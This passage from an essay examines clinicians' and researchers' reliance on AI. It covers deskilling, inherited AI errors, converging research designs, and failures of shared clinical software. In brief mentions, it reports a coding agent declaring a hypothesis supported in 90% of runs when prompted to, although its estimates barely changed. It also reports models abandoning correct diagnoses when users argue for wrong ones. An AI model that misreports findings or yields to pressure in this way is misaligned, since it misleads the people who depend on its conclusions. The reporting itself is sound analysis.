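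Results from the days when the software was on add to the doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 colonoscopies, which is also below the 28.4% from before anyone had AI, though that difference could be chance. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection with or without the software, as happened here. The Polish figures also fit an explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that the trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups.

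The two centres with the highest rates before AI also had the largest falls, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even without a change in practice. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but call it skill reallocation rather than deskilling. When a tool reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may search each frame less closely and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or telling harmless growths from dangerous ones. The study did not measure how endoscopists divided their attention. Even if the letter is right, endoscopists would get less practice at spotting polyps, which is the skill they need to check the tool.

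### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. In the trial, each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

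| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed detectably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

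Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The Polish drop may therefore reflect a habit of searching less closely that fades once the tool is gone. The studies also used different measures, and if the Polish endoscopists were mainly missing very small adenomas, a similar drop would not have shown up in the Norwegian count of polyps over 5 millimetres.

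Two other studies point more towards learning than loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues caution that endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance after training with AI, but from only six endoscopists. Lasting loss of skill is therefore unproven. A clinic that alternates between aided and unaided work, as the Polish centres did, has more reason to worry about it than one that has stopped using a tool.

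### Repeating an AI's mistake after it has gone

Clinicians could keep their general skill and still pick up a tool's particular errors. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with students and online volunteers in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples made of dark and light cells, and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant disease, and for the other half mostly light cells did. A simulated AI gave advice that was always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and correct for all others.

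In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with this AI and then 25 without it, while 99 others never used it. On the type of sample that the AI got wrong, the first group made errors 35% of the time with the AI and 18% afterwards, without it. The other group's error rates were 6% and 5%.

In the third experiment, practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. Participants who began unaided made errors on 7% of these samples, then on 37% once they had the AI. Those who began with the AI went from 37% to 33% when it was removed, a change that could be due to chance. This group also tended to repeat the AI's mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

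These results mean that an unaided read offers less protection against shared errors when the readers have used the same AI before. After the AI was removed, two people picked at random from the second experiment's AI group would both misjudge one of these samples about 3% of the time (0.18²), compared with 0.25% for two people who never had it (0.05²). A clinic would record both judgements as unaided, and neither person would have seen the other's answer, but they would share errors because they had learned from the same source.

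Doctors may resist an AI's errors better than volunteers who learned a rule minutes earlier and had no patients to worry about. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes the nearest evidence from clinicians, a case study by Kwong and colleagues. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out what it relied on. The case study shows that clinicians can pick up a model's way of making decisions, but not that they pick up its errors. People can also learn good habits from an AI, as the trainees reading lung scans did when they stayed more accurate after losing theirs.

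### Having a doubt and keeping it private

Clinicians seem to have plenty of doubts about AI in general. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at one US health system, and 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. It is harder for clinicians to tell a senior colleague that they doubt a particular answer.

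The evidence on this is mostly testimony. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake is usually detectable, for example from the uncertainty in their voice, but that AI may be wrong with confidence and "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". Seventeen of the 22 raised the danger of confident errors. Some described tools they had used and others described tools they expected, and nobody observed a junior doctor staying silent.

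A second-year emergency doctor found AI reassuring and compared it to "a silent supervisor". But a human supervisor would ask questions back, and might learn that the patient's blood pressure differs between his arms. The Alaskan doctor who increasingly uses OpenEvidence instead of consulting a large medical centre also gives up that exchange. Two people's accounts cannot show how often AI replaces a conversation with a colleague.

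Fear of blame could also keep doubts private. A cardiologist in Jordan said of overriding an AI before a bad outcome, "I will be asked why I did not follow it". The cardiologist would still be responsible if the AI's advice turned out to be mistaken. A psychiatrist said that Jordanian law does not settle who is liable when a doctor follows wrong AI advice.

A short calculation shows how unequal blame would affect a decision. Suppose that either the doctor or the AI is right, and let p be the doctor's own estimate of the chance that it is the doctor. Suppose also that a wrong override brings k times as much blame as wrongly following the AI. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would override when:

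**p > k ÷ (1 + k)**

If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the doctor's threshold for overriding is 50% confidence that the AI is wrong. If a wrong override brings twice the blame, the threshold rises to 67%, and the doctor follows the AI in some cases where they think it is probably wrong. The cardiologists in Mahdavi's study wanted to be 65% to 69% confident before disregarding an AI, as if a wrong override would bring about twice the blame. They may have had other reasons, such as respect for the AI's accuracy. The radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study who felt legally compelled to follow up positive AI findings described similar pressure.

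Staff with less authority may find it even harder to disagree with a tool. An oncology nurse in Jordan said they would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". This trust is reasonable, but it leaves the nurse with little standing to object when an approved tool is wrong about a particular patient.

### Is AI just another expert whose reasoning is hidden?

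How much a clinician should defer to an AI system depends partly on what sort of authority it is. One view is that it is nothing new, because treating doctors have always relied on radiologists and pathologists whose reasoning they cannot fully follow, and an expert who recognises a tumour at a glance often cannot explain how. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) attribute the sharpest version of this argument to the education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi, who conclude that trying to see inside the "black box" is a mistake. They say students should instead learn to work with judgements that nobody can trace, whether from people or machines.

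Hanhart and Zohar accept that human expertise is opaque too, but deny that relying on a radiologist is like relying on a model. A doctor can question a radiologist, argue with them and hold them responsible. They also argue that a radiologist's mistakes are individual, while a model's mistakes affect whole groups of patients in every hospital that uses it. They cite a sepsis model deployed in hundreds of US hospitals that missed 67% of septic patients when outside researchers tested it. Finally, they argue that a model's accuracy describes a population, whereas the doctor has to decide about one person.

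These replies are not equally strong. A radiologist's track record is also a population figure, so the last reply works only because the radiologist can say what is unusual about this patient. The claim about errors is partly right, but people's mistakes are less individual than it implies, since the trainees who read lung scans without AI misread many of the same scans as one another.

The point about questioning is the strongest, although chatbots complicate it because a doctor can ask one for its reasons and argue with it. The reply may be unreliable, since Lopez and colleagues found that some models abandon a correct diagnosis when someone argues for a wrong one. No one can hold the chatbot responsible either. Hanhart and Zohar would therefore place trust in the developers, regulators and hospitals, who can answer for their choices, and have the doctor decide separately whether to rely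 on each output.

Whether doctors can disagree with an AI depends on what else they have to look at. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI in three departments of one hospital. Only the radiologists reading chest CT scans worked through their disagreements with it. They could scroll through neighbouring slices, adjust the contrast and compare older images. In the other two departments, radiologists either accepted the AI's output without scrutiny or dismissed it. One of these departments used single hand X-rays, which offered almost nothing to check the AI against. When choosing a tool, a hospital can ask what clinicians could examine if they doubted its answer.

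Hanhart and Zohar also warn that agreement with an opaque system can make a doctor more certain without adding any evidence. Whether agreement adds evidence depends more on whether the doctor reached the answer independently than on whether the system is opaque. In the earlier examples, the clinician is right on 80% of cases and the model on 90%. If the clinician answers first, the two agree on 724 of 1,000 cases and are wrong on 4 of those. If the clinician sees the model's answer first and follows it half the time, they agree on 862 and are wrong on 52 of those. Agreement is much stronger evidence in the first situation, even though the model is equally opaque in both.

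### Practising without the tool

The obvious remedy for lost ability is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduled periods with the system off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed alongside theirs, propose AI-off sessions and formal skill tests for trainees. These proposals have not been tested.

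The Polish study gives a reason for caution about relying on unaided practice. Its endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and detection fell in those unaided procedures. If AI caused the fall, alternating days with and without it did not prevent it. The Norwegian results leave open whether longer breaks would work better.

For a separate audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the three months before AI, so such an audit can assess a department but not an individual doctor.

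Switching AI off can also disadvantage patients, since the inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps with it. Hanhart and Zohar suggest that trainees who read images record their own reading before seeing the AI's output, and that a supervisor settle any disagreement, so the patient still benefits from both readings. This also protects against what they call never-skilling, in which a trainee who has always had AI never develops the skill. The process takes a few minutes per case and suits still images better than colonoscopy, where the software marks the live video.

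Old cases with confirmed diagnoses are another option. They put no patient at risk, and including some that the tool gets wrong can show clinicians whether they have absorbed its errors.

### Warnings and recorded reasons

In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings reduce errors. They used the same tissue samples and told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the three groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. When the students later worked without the AI, their error rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but those differences could be due to chance. A general warning about AI errors also helped in a second experiment, but in a third, people who had received the warning still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

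The students who were told nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, yet they still followed it. A warning may therefore work by prompting people to check, which would make a reminder beside each case more useful than a line in the training manual. A 20-hour course did not prevent automation bias among the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study, whereas warning signals beside ChatGPT's recommendations improved doctors' scores in a later trial.

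The remedy of recording reasons comes mostly from the teaching of diagnosis. Hanhart and Zohar cite a review by Norman and colleagues which found that general lessons about cognitive bias do not reliably make doctors more accurate. Deliberate reflection, in which the doctor lists the patient's findings for and against the leading diagnosis, has a repeatable benefit. In the chest-pain case, the doctor would list the unequal blood pressures as evidence against the leading diagnosis, whatever the chatbot had suggested.

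If software requires a reason only when a clinician overrides the AI, agreeing is quicker. Requiring reasons in both cases removes that difference, but people who must justify every routine agreement will soon enter meaningless reasons. Based on the earlier figures, a reviewer would have to examine about 180 agreements to find one shared error when the clinician answered first, but only about 17 when the clinician saw the AI's answer first. A clinic could therefore ask for reasons when the clinician did not record an answer before seeing the AI's and a mistake would be dangerous.

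### Assigning a dissenter and protecting objectors

Some committees outside medicine assign a member to argue against a proposal, as a devil's advocate. On a tumour board, one member could prepare the best case against the proposed plan. They would work from the original notes and scans instead of the AI's summary, because a dissenter who prepares with the same AI is unlikely to provide an independent check. The role would give a junior doctor permission to object, which the Jordanian surgeon thought juniors lacked. But colleagues may discount an objection that they know someone had to make. Rotating the role and asking for a specific finding or test, rather than general doubt, might help.

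Protecting people who object is also an idea from wider safety work. Abu Assab and colleagues recommend that hospitals set out how staff should document, challenge and override AI outputs. To deal with unequal blame, such a policy would have to require hospitals to judge both overriding the AI and following it by what the clinician knew at the time. In the calculation above, that would bring the threshold for overriding back to 50%. A hospital can promise this for its own reviews and discipline, but it cannot bind a court.

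Clinicians also need someone to receive their objections. Hanhart and Zohar note that the diagnostic models they discuss stay fixed once regulators have cleared them, so a clinician who overrules one corrects that decision without changing how the model handles the next patient. A hospital could name a person who receives these objections, looks for similar ones and tells the clinician what happened. Nurses and technicians, who often see the output before a doctor does, would need to be able to report to that person directly.

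## Preserving disagreement over research questions and evidence reviews

Clinicians can only make an informed choice between treatments that somebody has compared, so disagreement about research matters too. While a wrong diagnosis harms one patient, a badly chosen research question can leave many doctors without the evidence they need, even if researchers answer it correctly.

### Who frames a question, and who can object

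Researchers usually define a clinical question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). In a drug trial, they decide which patients to include, what the comparison group receives instead of the drug (the comparator) and what to measure. Clinicians and librarians have used PICO since the 1990s, according to *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots’ Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions*, a study in which three chatbots wrote 45 such questions.

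Co-investigators can object to the framing of a research question while they plan the trial, and funders' reviewers and ethics committees can object before it starts. Later, systematic reviewers gather all the studies on the question, decide which ones count as evidence, and rate each trial's risk of bias. A guideline panel then turns the results into recommendations.

LLMs can be used in all of these steps. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes LLMs that summarise earlier trials and extract their eligibility criteria for people designing new ones. *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* tested LLMs at writing and scoring trial proposals. If applicants write proposals with the same LLM that reviewers use to score them, the reviewers' check is no longer independent.

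Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could create monocultures across whole scientific fields, with one way of producing knowledge crowding out the others. Scientists may then suffer an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also treat a tool as neutral when it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett's argument is conceptual and does not include measurements of these effects, and they do not oppose all use of AI in research.

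### An illustration: two trials with the same gap

In this invented example, two teams are each planning a trial of a new tablet for knee osteoarthritis. Both ask the same LLM to frame the trial, and both get a design that compares the tablet with a placebo and measures pain after 12 weeks. The funder's reviewer asks the same model what a good trial would look like, gets the same answer, and approves both applications because they match it.

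Without the model, the reviewer might have objected that doctors already offer these patients supervised exercise. Patients need to know whether the tablet works better than exercise, and whether they will walk more easily in a year. But comparing the tablet with a placebo and scoring pain at 12 weeks are both respectable choices, so the applications contain no obvious mistake.

Suppose pain falls by 20 points on a 100-point scale with the placebo and by 30 with the tablet, and would fall by 32 with exercise. With 200 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, each trial will typically estimate the tablet's advantage over placebo at about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 14. The second trial replicates the first, both are correct, and combining them narrows the interval to about 7 to 13.

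Yet the tablet is slightly worse than exercise, and no statistical check on these trials can reveal it. Neither trial included anyone who received exercise, so the data would look the same whether exercise reduced pain by 10 points or 50. Recruiting more patients or reanalysing the results would only give a more reliable answer to the question the teams asked. Similarly, if the teams stopped following patients at 12 weeks, nobody can calculate how well those patients walked after a year.

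Analysts can sometimes compare two treatments indirectly, using separate trials that tested each against the same comparator. However, that requires another team to have studied exercise, which is less likely when teams frame the question the same way.

Suppose the two team leaders and the reviewer would each independently think of the objection about exercise 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of them raises it is then 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. If the model leaves exercise out, and each person who thought of it drops the idea half the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. If the model mentions exercise, and each person who had not thought of it adopts the idea half the time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3³ = 97%. Across many such objections, the model would have to mention more than about 61% of them for the group to raise more objections with it than without it.

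### Whether models suggest the usual design

Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the title, summary and intervention of 20 trials published or registered after its training data ended, and asked it to design each trial. Two clinical experts then compared its designs with the real ones. The treatment and control groups matched 93% of the time, but the eligibility criteria matched only 55% of the time and the outcome measures 53%.

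Jin and colleagues infer that the model may recommend the comparators that similar trials use most often, though the titles and summaries may also have revealed some comparators. Recommending the most common comparators would produce the kind of convergence in the example. The outcomes varied more, so two teams might well receive different ones. The study used an old model and did not test whether different users get the same design.

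The way researchers test models may encourage conventional trial designs. In *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, a model has to pick the treatment groups that best match a real trial. It can score well without assessing whether the trial should have used a different comparator.

### Agreement in systematic reviews and guidelines

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring agreement between users in medicine. Four LLMs rated 200 published trials, half of them with RoB 2, the newer of two standard tools for judging risk of bias. A second researcher then repeated the ratings from a new session and account, much as a second reviewer might consult the same model.

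On RoB 2, each model's two sets of ratings agreed with each other at 0.34 to 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement), but with the published human ratings at only 0.06 to 0.13. Trained people typically agree with one another at 0.15 to 0.20, according to Nyrhi and colleagues. Two reviewers who copied their ratings from one model would therefore look more reliable than two people usually do, without being any closer to the published ratings. The comparison is rough because the figures for trained people come from other research and the published ratings may be wrong.

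Guidance from Cochrane and other bodies calls for at least two people to screen titles and abstracts when choosing which studies to include in a review. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, propose accepting a decision automatically when three LLMs agree and leaving the rest to people. Across six datasets, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of abstracts and kept 85% to 100% of the relevant studies among those.

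In the worst dataset, which had only 106 agreed abstracts, all three models had therefore rejected about 15% of the relevant studies, and nobody would have looked at those again. As a safeguard, Hilkenmeier and colleagues have people first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts themselves and abandon the method if the models do badly on that sample.

Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, kept two human reviewers and added GPT-5 in three orthopaedic reviews. Among the 251 full papers assessed, GPT-5 found one relevant study that both human reviewers had missed and wrongly rejected two that they had included. It also matched the final decision in all seven cases where the human reviewers disagreed.

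The design could not reveal errors that the people and GPT-5 shared, because the researchers assumed that a decision was correct whenever the two agreed. GPT-5 had also screened the 4,353 abstracts beforehand and rejected all but those 251, so the human reviewers never had the chance to object to its 4,102 rejections.

In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 nine questions that a European Hernia Society panel had answered in 2017, along with 52 papers. The model's recommendations fully or almost fully matched the panel's on six of the nine questions. However, the model had also received the panel's guideline, with instructions not to simply copy it, so the match is weak evidence of independent judgement.

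The differences mostly arose where the evidence was very poor. The panel made no recommendation on whether to watch and wait when a hernia causes few symptoms, or on whether keyhole surgery is better than open surgery. GPT-5.1 weakly recommended watching and waiting, and keyhole surgery for suitable patients. Its advice may be reasonable, but doctors who read "no recommendation" learn that the matter is unsettled. If panels in several countries drafted their guidelines with the same model, each might issue the same weak recommendation, and readers could take the agreement as a sign that the evidence was stronger than it is. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the related concern that chatbots may turn a panel's cautious wording into definite advice.

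### Peer reviewers who raise the same objections

Editors ask for several reviews because different readers notice different problems. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study in which two reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticism in common. Most of the evidence on peer review comes from computer science.

Gusev used an LLM to list the problems that each peer review raised, then measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they shared divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, a large AI conference, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 meeting to 21.3% for 2027. Each review raised about as many problems as before, but the average number of different problems raised by three reviews together fell from 19.9 to 19.0.

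Gusev also ran the reviews through software that detects LLM-written text. In the two most recent ICLR years, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points. The gap was clear at PLOS and F1000, which publish a lot of biomedical research, but could have been due to chance at BMC Medicine, the one purely medical journal.

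Similar wording explains only a small part of this. When Gusev had an LLM polish or rewrite old human reviews while keeping their points, overlap rose by less than one percentage point. But the comparison does not prove that LLMs caused the rest. Reviewers who choose to use LLMs may differ from those who don't, and overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some shared criticisms may also identify serious flaws that one reviewer would have missed without an LLM.

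In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems working alone review 60 ICLR papers. The systems' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews comment on originality less often, so a reviewer's objection that a question is not worth asking may be especially easy to lose.

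In a randomised trial at another AI conference, ICML 2026, allowing reviewers limited use of LLMs made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged, according to Gusev's summary. This result is less worrying than Gusev's findings but does not contradict them, because reviewers' objections can become more alike even if their scores stay the same.

### The diversity of ideas and topics

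Almost all experiments on research ideas come from outside medicine. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models from four developers read materials-science papers and proposed hypotheses to extend them. By a standard measure of variety, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised that only to 3.6.

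People's ideas tend to vary more than LLMs' ideas, which makes pooling them more useful. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 social scientists and 25 LLMs to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial inequality. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average social scientist scored 0.411 and the average LLM 0.416. Pooling the predictions raised the social scientists' score to 0.584 but the LLMs' only to 0.475. Individually, the LLMs were much better than the social scientists at predicting which pairs of features mattered together, averaging 0.400 against 0.128.

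LLM ideas were also less varied than human ones in all five datasets that *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared, although the ideas were about products and everyday objects and the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the one experiment that included medical topics, Claude Haiku proposed a research direction tailored to each of 24 researchers, eight of them in medical AI. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a modest amount of repetition, with four of the 24 receiving an idea that repeated someone else's.

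Once somebody has fixed the question, AI can find many ways to answer it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two AI coding agents 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had already analysed, to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. The risk was in the conclusions, because when Claude Code was prompted to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while the estimates hardly changed. Varying the analysis also doesn't change the question, so in the osteoarthritis example, 20 different analyses would still all compare the tablet with a placebo.

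The largest study of research topics, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, including medicine. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. The researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far a batch of papers spread from its centre. By this measure, AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another.

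These findings resemble Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, in which each firm gains from an algorithm that leaves the group worse off. But most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, not chatbots that suggest questions. Hao and colleagues think researchers moved towards topics with plentiful data, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

Studies disagree on whether research papers have become more alike since chatbots came into use. *More of the same?* (2026) found that a growing share of papers contains passages similar to recent work, including in Europe PMC, a database of biomedical research, and describes LLM writing as a plausible but unproven cause. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found no change in the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics. Measured diversity fell in the health and life sciences, but much of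 the fall disappeared after the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, which suggests that standard formats had made the papers look more alike than they were.

### Fields that herd without AI, and models that widen the search

Researchers copied one another long before they had LLMs. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) describes a simulation in which scientists who strongly preferred theories that already looked successful converged on a narrow set of them. An LLM may propose a placebo for the osteoarthritis trial because people have already run many placebo-controlled trials, but an expert from the same field might have proposed one too. The model should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise have been asked.

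AI can also direct attention to neglected questions. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

Models can also generate objections that people overlook. In 2026, the AI conference AAAI provided LLM-written reviews alongside human ones. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues describe, participants rated the LLM reviews higher for finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. They also considered the LLM reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

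### A procedure for keeping rival framings

The following procedure tries to keep these benefits without losing objections that people would have raised themselves. No trial has tested it.

1. **Frame the question before consulting a model.** Each investigator separately writes down a population, comparator and outcome, along with the strongest objection to their own choice. The group should include a patient and someone who treats the condition differently. A reviewer does the same before reading the proposed design. As in diagnosis, this keeps a record of what people thought before they saw the model's answer.
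2. **Run separate searches.** One person searches the literature with their own terms and no LLM, while another may use one. Neither sees the other's results until both have finished.
3. **Ask for rival framings.** Someone gives the model the condition and the intervention but not the preferred design. They ask for several trials with different comparators and outcomes, and for the best argument against each. At least one rival must come from a person working without AI, because clever prompts have limits. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting made single ideas more novel, but that the models' ideas as a group stayed similar.
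4. **Record rejected alternatives.** The team notes who proposed each one, whether they had consulted a model, and why the team turned it down. The list goes to the funder and peer reviewers with the protocol.

A guideline panel can adapt the first step by having members vote privately on each question, with "no recommendation" as an option, before anyone sees a model's draft.

Separate searches also let a team estimate how many studies it has missed. Suppose the first search finds 40 relevant studies and the second finds 35, with 28 in common. The second search found 70% of the first one's studies, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about 70% of all the relevant studies. The estimated total is therefore 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50. The team has found 47, so it is probably missing about three.

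If the same model wrote both searches, they might have 34 studies in common instead of 28. The same calculation would then put the total at about 41, the number the team would have found. The team would conclude that its search was complete, although nine studies were missing.

For the osteoarthritis trial, the record of rejected alternatives might look like this:

| Alternative | Who proposed it | Why the team rejected it | What would change the decision |
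|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the tablet with supervised exercise | Physiotherapist, before consulting the model | Patients would know which treatment they had | Funding for a third group of patients |
| Measure walking after a year | Patient, before consulting the model | Longer follow-up costs too much | Routine clinic records that include walking tests |
| Include only patients over 75 | The model | Too few patients at the two hospitals | A third hospital joining the trial |

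A reviewer who would never have thought of exercise can read the first row and decide that the team's reason is not good enough.

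## Detecting a shared error after the tool is in use

Incident reporting starts when somebody notices a mistake, and two clinicians who make the same mistake have no disagreement to alert them to it. In the hypothetical clinic where each reader follows the model half the time, the first two readers agree on a wrong answer for 45 of every 1,000 scans. The clinic may learn of these errors only when a patient comes back with symptoms, perhaps years later.

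A rare fault in a shared tool is also hard to detect because each clinic has only a few cases. If the fault affects one patient in 2,000, a clinic that sees 5,000 patients a year will have two or three cases, which look like bad luck. A hundred such clinics will have about 250, but nobody sees the pattern unless someone pools the cases.

Two well-documented failures of shared clinical software show how long it can take to detect a shared error. They were a fault in a heart-risk calculator and the poor performance of a conventional statistical model, neither of which involved an LLM.

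### A heart-risk calculator with faults dating back seven years

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs in England used it to help decide whom to offer statins, with a treatment threshold of 20% until 2014 and 10% after that. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and the software supplier TPP built it into SystmOne, its record system for general practices.

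The fault lay in how SystmOne filled in the QRISK2 calculator. The two used different sets of codes for diagnoses. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the tool lacked some codes even before TPP integrated it, and that errors in translating one set into the other made the problem worse. The calculator could therefore start from the wrong medical history. The translation errors did not affect the score if a GP cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, according to an NHS England letter that Pulse's *In full* reprints. The online version was also unaffected.

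Suppose a patient's risk is 12% but the calculator in SystmOne shows 9%, so the GP does not offer a statin. A colleague who opens the same record to check will also see 9%. To find the mistake, the colleague would have to enter the patient's history by hand or use the online version.

Some of the faults dated from 2009, but TPP identified the translation errors only in April 2016. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before the tool was switched off. On 29 April, GPs received lists of patients who might need a review, which at first included only patients scored since October 2015. The calculator stayed available until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, directed TPP to disable it. TPP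 had fixed the problem by 9 June.

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about 14 patients per practice per year, and most of the errors were small, so a GP would have had little chance of noticing them. MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients to be low, and TPP expected only a "handful" to need another appointment because their score had crossed a treatment threshold.

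Finding out who had received the wrong treatment was harder than correcting the software. SystmOne recalculated each score from the patient's latest data, so a change could reflect the fault, the patient's age or a new illness. Some patients on statins now scored below 10%, but the drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what they would have scored without it. GPs also had to work out whether they "would have made a different decision at the time", as the GP Grant Ingrams said in Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). A national agency had to trace patients who had since moved to practices with other software and send their old and new scores to their current GPs.

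### A sepsis model trained on what clinicians had already noticed

The Epic sepsis model failed without any such malfunction. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the risk was high.

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which would happen half the time by chance. The model did so 63% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

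The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

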